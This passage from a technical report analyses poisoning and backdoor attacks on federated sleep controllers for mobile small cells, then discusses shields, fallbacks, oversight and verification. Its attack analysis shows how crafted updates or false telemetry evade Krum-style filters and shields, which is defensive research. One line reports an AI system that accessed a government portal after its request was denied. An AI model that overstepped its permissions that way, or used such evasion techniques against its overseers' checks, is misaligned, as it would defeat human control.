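where b is the cell's throughput, ε its packet loss rate and P its power use. The papers do not state the units. If b is in megabits per second and P in watts, a cell in the eight-cell study uses 20 watts when active and 7 in deep sleep. With no lost packets, it scores 0.1b − 0.2 when active and −0.07 in deep sleep, so deep sleep pays only when its own traffic is below 1.3 Mbps. The cell gets no credit for traffic that the macro station carries in its place.

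Each small cell trains its own deep Q-learning network and sends the parameters to the macro station. The macro station averages them with equal weights and returns the result, which replaces every cell's network. In the eight-cell study, at 40 Mbps and with no attacker, cells that shared their models earned much higher rewards than cells that learned alone.

### One malicious cell among eight

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks in the eight-cell network. In one, two free riders returned the shared model without training it. In another, a single malicious cell falsified the rewards in 5% of its training records. Those were only 0.625% of the network's records, but the cell had 12.5% of the weight in the average. In the third, a single malicious cell planted a backdoor using invented records, again 5% of its total. These trained the model to put a cell into deep sleep whenever its load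 was extremely high, so an attacker could trigger the backdoor with one phone that generates heavy traffic.

At 70 Mbps, false rewards cut energy efficiency (total throughput divided by total power) by 18%. The backdoor cut it by 52%. The free riders did less harm than the false rewards.

It is unclear whether the 18% loss in efficiency came from cells wasting power or carrying less traffic. The paper's text describes false rewards that favour staying active, which would mostly waste electricity, but its equation lowers the reward for staying active and raises it for sleeping, which would degrade service.

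The 52% is surprisingly large for an attack that depends on a trigger, and the paper does not report how often the trigger was present. Since 70 Mbps was the heaviest load tested, ordinary busy hours may have resembled the trigger closely enough to activate the attack. In an emergency network, that would be worse than a trigger only the attacker knows. A wildfire could activate the attack without the attacker doing anything more, and any cell running the shared model might go into deep sleep just as calls surged.

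### Removing outliers with refined-Krum

Zhang and colleagues adapted a defence called Krum, which uses only the update closest to its neighbours. They argued that relying on one cell's model is unstable and wastes most of the benefit of sharing. Their version, refined-Krum, keeps every model that seems legitimate and does not need the number of attackers as an input.

The server first measures how far each cell's parameters θₙ have moved from the last shared model θ_G. It then adds up the differences between that distance and every other cell's:

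Gₙ = ‖θₙ − θ_G‖

Dₙ = Σₖ |Gₙ − Gₖ|

The server sorts the cells by D and finds the largest gap between neighbouring values. If that gap is much larger than the average gap, the server treats every cell above it as malicious, averages the other cells' models, and has the macro station control the excluded cells. Otherwise, it uses only the model with the smallest D.

Suppose seven honest updates have lengths of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and an attacker's update has a length of 2.5. The honest cells' D values are between 2.0 and 2.8, and the attacker's is 9.2. The largest gap, from 2.8 to 9.2, is 6.4. This is about six times the average gap, so the server removes the attacker.

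The method fails if the attacker sends an update of length 1.2 in the opposite direction from the honest ones. G measures only length, so it treats two opposite updates of equal length as identical. The attacker ties with two honest cells for the lowest D, 0.7. The largest gap, 0.4, is nearly three times the average and separates the honest cells with the shortest and longest updates from the rest. If the server considers that gap large enough, it excludes those two honest cells and keeps the attacker. Otherwise, it has to choose one of the three tied models, one of which is the attacker's.

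The same flaw affects the ordinary Krum that both studies use for comparison. Blanchard and colleagues defined Krum using the distances between whole updates and counted only the nearest ones. The version in these two papers compares only the updates' lengths and counts all of them, so it always selects an update of middling length, whatever its direction. The simulation code may have differed from the printed equations, but nothing in either paper suggests that it did.

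Refined-Krum restored almost all of the efficiency lost to false rewards and some of that lost to the backdoor. It did better than the length-only Krum against both attacks. The paper shows these results in graphs and gives no recovery percentages. The attackers did not try to match the length of honest updates, so the tests did not cover this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that keeping malicious participants out matters more than including honest ones. That priority is reasonable for eight cells with ten phones each, but not for a group that includes the stadium station.

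### Three malicious cells among twenty

When all cells had identical conditions, three poisoned models stood clearly apart from the others in a plot of their parameters. The twenty-cell study gave the cells different numbers of phones and different traffic. With this uneven data, the unpoisoned models were scattered too, and the poisoned ones no longer stood out.

Zhang and colleagues compared a simple attack with two that they designed to escape detection. In the simple one, malicious cells turned high positive rewards into negative ones in about 5% of their records.

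The first of the paper's own attacks generates fake parameters with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. The real examples are the shared models that the malicious cell receives, one per round. After training, the cell replaces only the shared model's output layer with generated parameters and sends the result back. With the layer sizes in the paper, the output layer holds about 100 of the model's roughly 3,300 parameters. The attacker needs no traffic records, so even a fake participant could do this if the server admitted it.

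Their other attack reverses a sign in the malicious cell's Q-learning update, so that Q approaches the negative of its usual target. If the three modes were worth 2, 1 and 0, the cell would learn values near −2, −1 and 0 and choose the worst mode. A penalty on the distance from the shared model keeps the false update small.

The table shows the losses with three malicious cells. Efficiency is throughput divided by power, so the last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that both percentages come from the same runs.

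| Attack | Loss of throughput | Loss of energy efficiency | Implied change in power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards | 10.2% | 3.9% | −7% |
| Generated fake parameters | 36.5% | 28.7% | −11% |
| Updates kept close to the shared model | 69.3% | 79.5% | +50% |

False rewards and fake parameters apparently made the cells sleep too much. An operator that watched only its electricity bill might mistake the effect of these two attacks for an improvement. The third attack, which reversed the Q value, made the network use more power to carry less traffic. This would happen if cells slept when they were busy and stayed active when they were quiet, as a reversed Q value should make them do.

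The paper's abstract puts the damage from the two designed attacks at 34% and 77%. These figures match neither the throughput losses nor the efficiency losses in the results, so it is better to use the more detailed figures from the results.

### Finding malicious models with an autoencoder

One of the two defences in the twenty-cell study runs at the server. The server uses the length comparison above to pick a few cells that seem reliable, then trains an autoencoder on their parameters. The autoencoder reconstructs every cell's parameters, and the server excludes each model whose reconstruction error is above the average.

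Unless all the errors are equal, some are above average, so this rule excludes at least one participant in every round, even when nobody is attacking. The first step also lets in an attacker whose update has a typical length, and the autoencoder then learns to treat the attacker's parameters as normal.

### Letting each cell decide what to learn

The other defence uses knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs instead of copying its parameters. Each cell keeps a local model, which alone controls the cell, and receives the shared model as a separate copy called the meme model. Shen, Jia and colleagues (2020) introduced this arrangement in *Federated Mutual Learning* to let participants with uneven data keep models suited to their own circumstances, not to provide security.

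Zhang and colleagues added a check. The cell runs both models on its own recent records and converts their Q values into probabilities with the softmax function, under which Q values of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. It then measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If the divergence exceeds a threshold Θ, the cell treats the shared model as possibly poisoned. The local model then learns only from the cell's own rewards, and the meme model learns to imitate the local model. If the divergence is below Θ, the local model learns both from its rewards and from the meme model. In either case, the cell sends the meme model back for averaging.

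The table gives throughput and energy efficiency, in that order, as a share of their values in a network without attackers.

| Attack | Malicious cells | Length-only Krum | Autoencoder | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards | 5 of 20 | At least 95% for both | Almost 100% for both | At least 95% for both |
| Generated fake parameters | 3 of 20 | Close to no defence | About 82% and 78% | 95.3% and 95.7% |
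| Updates kept close to the shared model | 3 of 20 | At best 74.6% and 72.3% | 81.2% and 82.3% | Almost 100% and at least 94.2% |

The autoencoder's figures against fake parameters are estimates, because the paper reports gains of 29.9% and 9.4% without stating what they are percentages of. If they are gains over the attacked network, the figures are 82% and 78%, which fits the paper's remark that performance was still much worse than without an attack.

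In another test, the attack that keeps updates close to the shared model began at about episode 50, and distillation began at about episode 125. Each episode covers a 24-hour traffic pattern. Throughput and efficiency rose again after distillation started, so it can apparently help a network that has been under attack for some time.

### What the comparison leaves out

Distillation clearly did best in these simulations, but they do not show that it beats Krum as Blanchard and colleagues defined it. The published Krum might also fail here, since uneven data violate its assumptions and one of the attacks is designed to stay close to the honest models. It would at least detect an update that points the wrong way, but even that may not be enough. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces an attack that turns the combined update as far as possible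 from its honest direction. The attack defeated an aggregation rule that checks both length and direction.

The evaluation also omits a more important comparison, with a network in which every cell learns alone. When the shared model is badly poisoned, the check fails and honest cells learn alone anyway. The 95% recovery may therefore mainly reflect how well 20 isolated cells perform. If so, an operator could get most of the protection by not sharing models at all. The eight-cell study did find a large benefit from sharing, but with different traffic and no attacker.

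The defence also leaves the shared model open to poisoning, because cells still send parameters for the server to average. Existing cells can ignore a bad shared model, but a new cell has no experience to check it against. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) studies a design in which participants send only their predictions on a common set of examples. A prediction consists of probabilities that add up to one, so an attacker cannot send an enormous value. The sleep controller's server lacks this protection. In tests on images, simple attacks barely reduced the design's accuracy when 45% of participants were malicious, while ordinary averaging collapsed at 10%. Attacks tailored to predictions still got past existing defences.

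The twenty-cell study also did not test a backdoor, the attack that did the most damage in the eight-cell network. The check on ordinary records would probably miss one, because the two models' outputs would match until the trigger appeared. Imitating the meme model on those same records may also fail to pass on the hidden behaviour, but that needs testing.

### Checking the bound on wrong actions

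Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that distillation limits the harm from any poisoning attack. Their upper bound on the probability that an honest cell chooses a wrong action is Θ divided by the average of E₀, where E₀ is the smallest divergence that changes the preferred action in a given state. The corrections and examples that follow are this report's own calculations.

With q₁, q₂ and q₃ as the Q values from highest to lowest, and aᵢ = exp(qᵢ), the paper prints:

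E₀ = a₁ · ln(2a₁) + a₂ · ln(2a₂) − (a₁ + a₂) · ln(a₁ + a₂)

The printed formula omits the division by a₁ + a₂ + a₃ that the softmax function requires. For Q values of 2, 1 and 0, it gives 1.12 instead of the correct 1.12/11.1 = 0.101. Adding 1 to all three Q values leaves the probabilities unchanged, so E₀ should stay the same, but the printed formula's result rises to 3.05.

The mistake makes the defence look stronger than it is. With a threshold of 0.01, the printed formula gives a limit of 0.9% on wrong actions, while the corrected formula gives 10%, about 11 times as high. The paper does not report the threshold it used, so the limit for its own simulations is unknown.

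The proof still fails with the corrected formula, because the formula divides by the average divergence needed to change the choice across all states, and an attacker can pick the states that need the least. Suppose four fifths of the states have Q values of 2, 1 and 0, and one fifth have 1.1, 1 and 0. Changing the choice in one of the nearly tied states takes a divergence of only 0.001. With the threshold still at 0.01, the corrected formula says the choice can change in at most 12% of states. An attacker who starts with the near ties can change it in about 30%.

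A wrong choice between actions with nearly equal Q values may do little harm if those values are accurate, but they are least likely to be accurate in rare situations. States where the policy has no clear preference can also matter a great deal. In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) found that malicious participants in a simulated landing task did more damage by interfering only where the policy's preference was weakest than by interfering everywhere.

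Limiting the average divergence also does not protect the choice in any particular state. The study trained on batches of 256 records, so a threshold of 0.01 allows a total divergence of 2.56 per batch. Measured in the direction that the proof uses, the divergence needed to change one choice is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. An attacker who could shape the shared model freely, as the proof supposes, could therefore change the choice in any three states of the batch, possibly including the state in which a paramedic is connected.

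The direction matters because KL divergence changes when the two models swap places. The algorithm checks D(meme‖local), but the proof limits D(local‖meme). The difference is minor for Q values of 2, 1 and 0, where the smallest divergence that flips the choice is 0.109 in the direction checked and 0.101 in the other. It can be large in other cases. If the meme model gives the third action a probability of 0.01%, where the local model gives it 9%, and keeps the other two in proportion, the divergence is 0.09 in the direction checked and 0.53 in the direction the proof limits.

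The proof also assumes that, without an attack, a cell would always learn the best action from its own data, in which case it would not need to share a model.

### What a sound guarantee requires

Proofs about attacks on shared reinforcement learning are possible under stricter conditions. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, have each participant collect a large batch of experience before it sends one estimate. Averaging over the batch makes honest estimates more alike, and the server combines them with a trimmed mean. With N participants, T samples each and a malicious share ε below one half, the largest error in the Q values is of the order of

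1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT)

where λ is how often participants meet the rarest combination of state and action. With three malicious cells among 20, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are 0.22 and 0.15 in units of 1/√(λT). A cell learning alone would have an error of 1 in those units, so sharing still pays. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid the second term, though it shrinks as honest participants gather more data. Their simpler method, in Maity and Mitra (2026), *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, has √ε in place of ε, which would raise the 0.15 to 0.39.

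These results apply only when all participants face the same decision problem, and they cover tables of Q values, not neural networks. Base stations in a village and a stadium face the same problem only if the state describes everything that makes the two places different. The formula also shows why rare emergencies are hard to learn. If λ is a hundred times smaller, participants need a hundred times as much data for the same error.

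### What an operator may conclude

The two studies are good evidence that a few captured cells can seriously degrade a shared sleep controller, even when they falsify few records or keep their updates small. The exact losses are specific to the simulated networks. Neither study reports how well the worst-served phone did or how long the longest interruption lasted, which matter more to an ambulance service than average throughput. The closest test beyond simulation is Gajjar and colleagues' attack on a power-saving rApp in a commercial emulator, but it altered the rApp's inputs, not its training.

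Keeping a local policy that the shared model cannot overwrite is worth copying. It requires no more data to be sent than ordinary federated learning, and it lets a cell keep working if the shared model goes bad. But the check before learning needs to be stricter than an average. The operator can keep a fixed list of dangerous states, such as a crowd, a failed neighbour or a connected ambulance, and reject any shared model that selects sleep in one of them. That list should include extreme load, the trigger in the eight-cell study. A separate limit on how many cells may sleep, based on remaining capacity, would cover some of the states the list misses.

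Distillation does not identify the malicious cells, so an engineer would not know which cabinet to visit. The autoencoder can help by flagging cells to investigate. Another option, proposed by Fang and colleagues, is to divide participants into groups, train a separate policy in each and have the policies vote on every action. With 20 cells in seven groups, three malicious cells could corrupt at most three policies, and the other four would still outvote them if they agreed. But each policy would learn from only two or three cells, so one malicious cell would make up a third or half of its group.

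Before adopting any of these defences, the operator should test three versions of the controller on its own traffic: one with plain averaging, one with the proposed defence and one in which every cell learns alone. If the cells that learn alone do nearly as well, sharing brings little benefit and adds a route for attack.

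## Limiting what a learned controller can do

A poisoned sleep controller disconnects callers only if the network carries out its commands. An operator can therefore assume the policy may be bad and limit what it can do. The defences that Wu and colleagues survey, such as adversarial training and distillation, mostly harden or monitor the policy itself. A limit outside the policy works equally well against poisoned training, a planted backdoor or an accidental error, as long as the attacker does not also control something the limit depends on.

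### Blocking unsafe actions

Shielding puts a separate program, the shield, between the controller and the network to check each action against a written safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for the shield. It can sit in front of the controller and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind the controller and replace any unsafe action before it reaches the network. The second arrangement suits a bought-in xApp because, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains, the shield can treat the policy as a black box.

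A shield often has to intervene well before the action that would cause harm. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. They compute the shield in advance as a game against the environment, in which a state counts as safe only if the controller can avoid harm whatever happens next. This requires a rough model of the environment that includes everything the real network might do. For example, if the model assumes that traffic cannot double within a minute, the shield no longer guarantees safety when traffic grows that fast.

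*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides the actions whose risk is too high. In one test, a simulated agent has to avoid a pursuer, and the shield assumes that the pursuer always makes the move most dangerous to the agent. A shield for a high-risk network needs to assume worst-case traffic in the same way, since one built for average traffic growth would fail in a wildfire.

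Designers can also build safety limits into training. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes a slice controller that broke fewer service guarantees during training because its designers included them as constraints. This produces a better policy, but an attacker who poisons the training can undo the improvement.

### Twenty cells and 100 Mbps

Suppose 20 small cells share the area of a large station that never sleeps and has 100 Mbps of capacity to spare. When a small cell sleeps, its traffic moves to the large station. The shield lets a group of cells sleep only if

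Σ Lᵢ ≤ C

where Lᵢ is the traffic of cell i, the sum covers every cell in the group, and C is the spare capacity. On a busy afternoon each cell carries 18 Mbps. Five cells need 90 Mbps, which fits, and six need 108, which does not. A poisoned policy may ask for all 20 to sleep, but the shield keeps 15 of them awake. At night each cell carries 4 Mbps and all 20 together need only 80. They may all sleep, so the rule costs nothing then.

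The shield must also allow for the time a cell takes to wake. If waking takes two minutes and a cell's traffic can grow by 0.5 Mbps a minute, the shield should count each cell at 1 Mbps above its present load. The limits stay the same, because 5 × 19 = 95 and 20 × 5 = 100. With a wake-up time of three minutes, only 18 cells could sleep at night.

The rule can fail even without an attacker if it is implemented carelessly. Once a cell sleeps, its own counter shows no traffic. If the shield uses that zero and still counts 100 Mbps of spare capacity, it will let five more cells sleep in the afternoon, and the large station will have to carry 180 Mbps. The shield should measure the spare capacity again after each change. After the first five cells go to sleep, that measurement would show only 10 Mbps left.

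The large station may have capacity for a paramedic's traffic but no usable signal in the basement where the paramedic is working, so a second rule should keep a cell awake while an ambulance depends on it.

### How false reports defeat the rule

The shield's protection depends on the accuracy of its measurements. The table shows what happens in the afternoon, when the true values are 18 Mbps of traffic in every cell and 100 Mbps of spare capacity at the large station.

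| False report | Cells allowed to sleep | Traffic that really moves | Excess over capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 90 Mbps | None |
| Three cells report no traffic | 8 | 144 Mbps | 44 Mbps |
| All 20 cells report 4 Mbps | 20 | 360 Mbps | 260 Mbps |
| The large station reports 360 Mbps to spare | 20 | 360 Mbps | 260 Mbps |
| Three cells report 100 Mbps each | 5 | 90 Mbps | None |

One false number from the large station does as much damage as false reports from all 20 small cells, so the station's spare capacity needs independent protection first, followed by the small cells' loads. Overstating load or understating spare capacity wastes electricity but does not overload anything, so the shield can compare each figure with the core network's records and use the higher load and the lower spare capacity. With three captured cells, it would then use 18 Mbps for each and again let only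 five cells sleep.

An attacker can also switch off a captured cell directly, and no shield can prevent that. An operator who expects to lose three cells this way should reserve 54 Mbps for those cells' traffic, which leaves enough capacity for two other cells to sleep.

Every command to the radios must also pass through the shield. The 6G survey places shielding in the near-real-time RIC, but a malicious xApp that can send commands directly to base stations would bypass it, and an intruder who controls the whole RIC would control the shield too. It is safer to run the shield on a separate machine and have each base station accept a sleep command only if the shield has signed it.

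### Shields that are partly learned

The capacity rule is easy to write because traffic loads can be added together. It is harder to predict which division of radio capacity will keep every slice within its delay limit, so some shields use a learned model. In *SafeSlice* (2025), a model predicts how far each proposed action would breach each slice's limits. If the predicted breach is too large, the shield picks the closest action that the model predicts will be safe. The operator then has to trust the prediction model instead of the policy, and an attacker could poison that model too.

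*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns a learned policy into readable formulas or if-then rules and runs the result with a shield in an xApp on an indoor 5G network with 14 phones. The readable policies achieved 78% of the original policy's reward for dividing capacity between network slices and 87% for handovers.

The shield first forces the action within fixed limits, such as the total capacity available. A small neural network then estimates the risk to service. If the risk is high, the shield replaces the action with one that worked in the most similar situation on record. This is reasonable in ordinary conditions, but the published method sets no maximum distance for a match, so during a wildfire the shield might replay an action from a busy Friday. False telemetry could also cause a harmful action to be recorded as safe. An operator who copies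 this design should apply the fixed limits last, so that they also cover the replayed action.

*FAROS* (2026) describes another slicing controller with a shield. It notes that if no forbidden action reaches the network, this shows that the shield enforced its rules, but not that the learned policy or the network is safe. In one version, the shield treats a state as poor if its service quality is in the lowest 35% of 518,430 training observations. Data from a badly run network would therefore set a low standard.

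### Limiting how fast settings change

An action can be within every fixed limit and still be too abrupt. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, found a slice controller that raised its allocation from 3 resource units to 29 when its inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.001. Measurement noise could be that large. If the operator limits changes to four units per decision, the first decision raises the allocation only to 7, and reaching 29 would take seven decisions. A correct reading at the second decision can then reverse the increase.

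The operator could let at most one cell go to sleep per minute. A compromised controller would then need 20 minutes to switch off all 20 cells at night, which gives an engineer time to respond. Waking should have no such limit, because a crowd may need every cell at once. For the same reason, a cell that has just woken should have to stay awake for a minimum time, but a sleeping cell should be able to wake at any time.

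A rate limiter needs a trustworthy clock and record of the last setting applied. If an intruder can restart the limiter and erase that record, each restart allows another change. A rate limiter also does not stop an attacker who moves a setting slightly every day, so the operator needs fixed limits on the setting as well.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A shield corrects individual actions, but a controller that keeps proposing bad ones should not stay in control. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers understand well. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. For the 20 cells, the simple controller might wake every cell and keep it awake.

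The operator has to trust the monitor, the fallback controller, the mechanism that switches between controllers, and the measurements they use. None of these should share software or a training server with the learned controller, because one intrusion could then disable both the learned controller and its safeguards.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar arrangement for video streaming. Their learned controller, Pensieve, chooses the quality of the next few seconds of video. The fallback makes the same choice with a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored. They compared three signs that Pensieve is out of its depth:

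- the recent network conditions look unlike the training data;
- five policies, trained from different random starting points, disagree about what to do;
- five estimates of the future reward disagree.

Rotman and colleagues tried 30 combinations in which the network differed from the one in training. Pensieve alone usually did worse than the simple rule, and sometimes worse than choosing at random. All three signals improved its average and worst results. Detecting unfamiliar conditions gave the best results on both measures. Disagreement between policies was the least useful signal, and its average was still below that of random choice. They suspect that good policies can differ even in familiar conditions, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret.

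On networks like those in training, the protected versions did worse than Pensieve alone but better than the simple rule. Each check took between 0.5 and 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an xApp. However, the tests contained no attacker. A falsified report of a quiet night looks familiar, so a monitor for a high-risk network should also watch for results that indicate a problem even when the reports look normal, such as failed calls or an overloaded large station.

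Learned controllers can also fail in conditions that look manageable. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) searches for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written ones. This excludes cases such as a complete outage, where every controller fails. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, the learned controller Sage, which decides how quickly to send data, achieved 94% less throughput than a hand-written alternative. Across three learned controllers, performance in the worst cases found was 43% to 64% below what was achievable.

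Retraining Sage on difficult cases only partly fixed the failure and made normal performance worse. Hè and colleagues instead derived short rules from what the better controller had done differently. The rules correct the learned controller only in states that match a known failure, and they closed 79% to 85% of the performance gap in the first round. This is a useful compromise between leaving the policy alone and replacing it. However, the worst case could be worse than the one the search found, by an unknown amount. The rules also use the same measurements as the controller, so a false report can cause errors in both.

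### When to switch, and when to switch back

Switching to the fallback at the first odd reading would trigger it too often. In one version of Rotman and colleagues' design, the monitor waits for three warnings in a row before switching. That takes 0.3 seconds for an xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds, but 45 minutes for an rApp that decides every 15 minutes. The rApp should switch to the fallback after one warning if an independent measurement confirms it.

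The design has no rule for switching back to the learned controller. If the network switches back as soon as conditions look normal, an attacker can make it alternate between the two controllers, and each change may disturb service. In a high-risk network, an engineer should first find out what caused the warning. The learned controller can then resume control of a few cells at a time.

An attacker may also try to trigger the fallback. Strange but harmless traffic could set off the monitor every day, much as a jammer can provoke a pause in learning. The harm depends on the fallback. Keeping 20 small cells awake for a day instead of in deep sleep would waste about 6 kilowatt-hours at the power levels in the eight-cell study. That matters little at a site with mains power, but a station running on batteries after a wildfire might lose power sooner. A fallback that gives each slice a fixed share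 could starve the ambulance slice during a surge, which may be the attacker's goal.

The operator should test whether the network can run on the fallback for days, and switch only the affected cells to it where possible. Raising the alarm threshold after a week of false alarms is dangerous, because the attacker may have caused the alarms so that the operator would raise it.

### When a site is cut off

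A cell that loses contact with the RIC cannot find out how many others are asleep. One solution is to make every permission to sleep expire after, say, ten minutes unless the shield renews it. If an enemy jams the link, the permissions then expire and the cells wake up instead of staying asleep.

Another solution is to divide the spare capacity in advance. If 20 cells share 100 Mbps, each may sleep whenever its own traffic is below 5 Mbps. The total can then never exceed 100 Mbps, even if the cells can't communicate with each other. All 20 may still sleep at night, when each carries 4 Mbps, but none may sleep in the afternoon. The operator loses only the energy savings from the five cells that could have slept during the day. Because a cell can sleep safely only while the large station is working, it should wake if it stops receiving that station's signal. A sleeping cell must also keep enough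 of its radio on to measure demand, or wake at a fixed time to check it.

### Human approval and overrides

People cannot approve decisions that an xApp makes ten times a second, but they can approve rare actions with wide effects. For the sleep controller, these might include switching off more than half the cells in a district, raising the limit on spare capacity or returning control after a fallback. If nobody answers an approval request, the cells should stay awake. Where waiting is dangerous, such as when an ambulance slice needs more capacity, the operator should approve the action in advance.

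Approval helps only if the engineer has reliable information. If the screen shows the same falsified counters that misled the controller, the engineer will see 20 quiet cells and agree to switch them off. The screen should therefore show the core network's figures. Requests also have to be infrequent. One a minute is 480 in an eight-hour shift, and few people would examine the last as carefully as the first.

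In 2026, whether operators let software act on its own depends on the action. The executives on Lycett's panel wanted to see a model's reasons first, but other operators already let software change some settings on its own. It is unclear which actions, if any, these operators reserve for a person.

Pearce asks how much autonomy is safe if an operator cannot prove what an AI agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. One of Pearce's examples is an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied. The TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, wants to replace trust with proof. A shield can supply part of that proof if it records each proposed action, the measurements it used and the action it allowed, but it cannot explain why the model proposed the action.

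The right to override should depend on how dangerous a mistaken override would be. Any engineer on duty or technician at the cabinet should be able to wake a cell. Forcing cells to sleep against the shield's rule should take two authorised people, because otherwise an insider or a thief with a cabinet key could do it alone. Overrides should expire so that an exception made for one night of repairs does not remain in force for a year.

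### Proving what a policy will do

Formal verification can show before installation that a policy never makes certain mistakes, which testing cannot do because it tries only some of the possible inputs. A verifier takes the neural network, a range of inputs and a description of a bad output, and either finds an input in that range that produces the bad output or proves that none exists.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applies formal verification to three learned controllers, including Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data. Checking several decisions in a row requires a linked copy of the neural network for each decision, so a policy with 48 neurons becomes a network of 240 over five decisions. The number of cases to check can double with every neuron added. Eliyahu and colleagues found that Aurora could keep its speed unchanged despite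 heavy packet loss. In runs of up to eight decisions, they found no case in which it failed to slow down eventually, but longer checks timed out after 24 hours.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) removed the limit on the length of the run. It proved that when the network is in poor condition, Aurora slows down at least once in any five consecutive decisions, whatever its starting point. Aurora therefore cannot continue indefinitely in those conditions without slowing down. The proof took about 4.5 hours.

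They also report proving that Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions, although Eliyahu and colleagues had found a case in which it kept slowing down. Both results can be right if the two teams checked different trained copies, since Amir and colleagues found that copies with similar rewards behaved differently outside their training data. A proof therefore covers only the trained copy that the verifier checked.

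Newer work checks larger policies, but only one decision at a time. Zangooei and colleagues compare two copies of a policy given slightly different inputs. For example, they test whether more demand from other slices could wrongly increase a slice's share. Each check had a ten-minute limit.

| Policy | Size | What the verifiers could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, checked by Amir and colleagues | 48 neurons | Some properties over unlimited runs |
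| Slice controller | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons | Every question about single decisions, with one of three verifiers |
| Larger version of Aurora | Layers of 128 neurons | Three properties, all proved for the middle 70% of each input's range and all violated over the full range |
| Pensieve, small and large | 27,142 and 103,174 parameters | Most questions for the middle 60% to 80% of each range, with many left open over the full range |

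The smaller version of Pensieve left about 45% fewer questions unanswered than the larger one and earned nearly the same reward, so a buyer can reasonably ask for the smallest policy that performs well.

The partial ranges deserve caution. The larger Aurora has nine inputs, so the middle 70% of each input's range covers only about 4% of the possible combinations. It also leaves out the extremes, where an emergency would be.

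The sleep controller in the twenty-cell study had roughly 3,300 parameters, so it may be feasible to check its individual decisions exhaustively. An operator could check, for example, whether a higher load ever changes its decision from staying awake to sleeping. Proving how the controller and a live network behave together is much harder. Hè and colleagues consider this impractical for Sage because the proof would need a mathematical model of the policy, queues, timing and changing links. *Canopy* (2024) builds verification into the training of such controllers because ordinary training often produces policies that violate the requirements.

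Even a verified policy can act on a false measurement, so verification does not replace the shield. The shield is also much easier to verify. An engineer can check its capacity rule by hand, and the check remains valid when the operator installs a new policy.

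## Testing before approval and responding to incidents

Before a learned controller manages live radios, the operator needs evidence that the controller's limits hold under attack and a plan for responding when they fail.

### Writing the test plan

The test plan starts from the threat model. For the thief with a cabinet key, an entry might give the attacker control of one of the eight stations for a week, knowledge of the aggregation rule, and a copy of the shared model every round. The pass mark might be that no phone loses service for more than 30 seconds during that week or the four weeks after it. Engineers should set the pass mark before the first run, because it is tempting to relax it once the results are known.

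The tester should then attack the defence as well as the controller. Each defence calls for a different attack, such as a trigger that resembles normal telemetry against ORAN-DEFEND, an update of ordinary length against refined-Krum, or a false capacity figure against the shield. If the team that built the defence can't think of an attack, that is only weak evidence that the defence is secure, so it is worth paying another team to look for one.

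Tests should keep the training data divided by the station that recorded it. Shuffling the records and dividing them evenly would give every station the same mixture, so no station in the test would have the stadium's distinct traffic pattern.

Model accuracy and average service both hide the failures that matter here. Suppose 20 cells serve ten phones each, and one cell loses service for 15 minutes. The network loses 150 of the day's 288,000 phone-minutes, so average availability is still 99.95%, even if one of the ten affected phones belongs to a paramedic. The plan should therefore require records of the longest interruption for any phone, failed emergency calls, and the service guarantees broken on each slice.

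The tester should keep measuring after the attack stops, because the effects of backdoors and false rewards can outlast it. The tester should also start a new average when the attack ends, so that readings taken during the attack don't distort the recovery time.

The test plan also needs to include genuine emergencies, because a defence that blocks every attack but rejects the readings from a wildfire has failed. Each test needs several runs with different random starting points, since a single result may be due to chance.

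Frequent updates make it harder to keep up with testing. Liang and Zhang list continuous integration and deployment, which releases new software often and largely automatically, as one of O-RAN's security advantages because patches arrive sooner. But each retrained policy has to pass the tests again before the pipeline installs it.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a controller completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

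p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An xApp that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the xApp makes ten decisions a second, a 1% failure rate would mean 360 wrong decisions an hour. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

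The trials must also be independent. Three hundred consecutive minutes of one quiet night are closer to one trial than to 300, because the traffic hardly changes. Repeating the test until the controller passes also invalidates the calculation. A controller that fails 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. If engineers patch it 14 times without fixing the real fault and test each version, there is about a 50% chance that at least one version passes.

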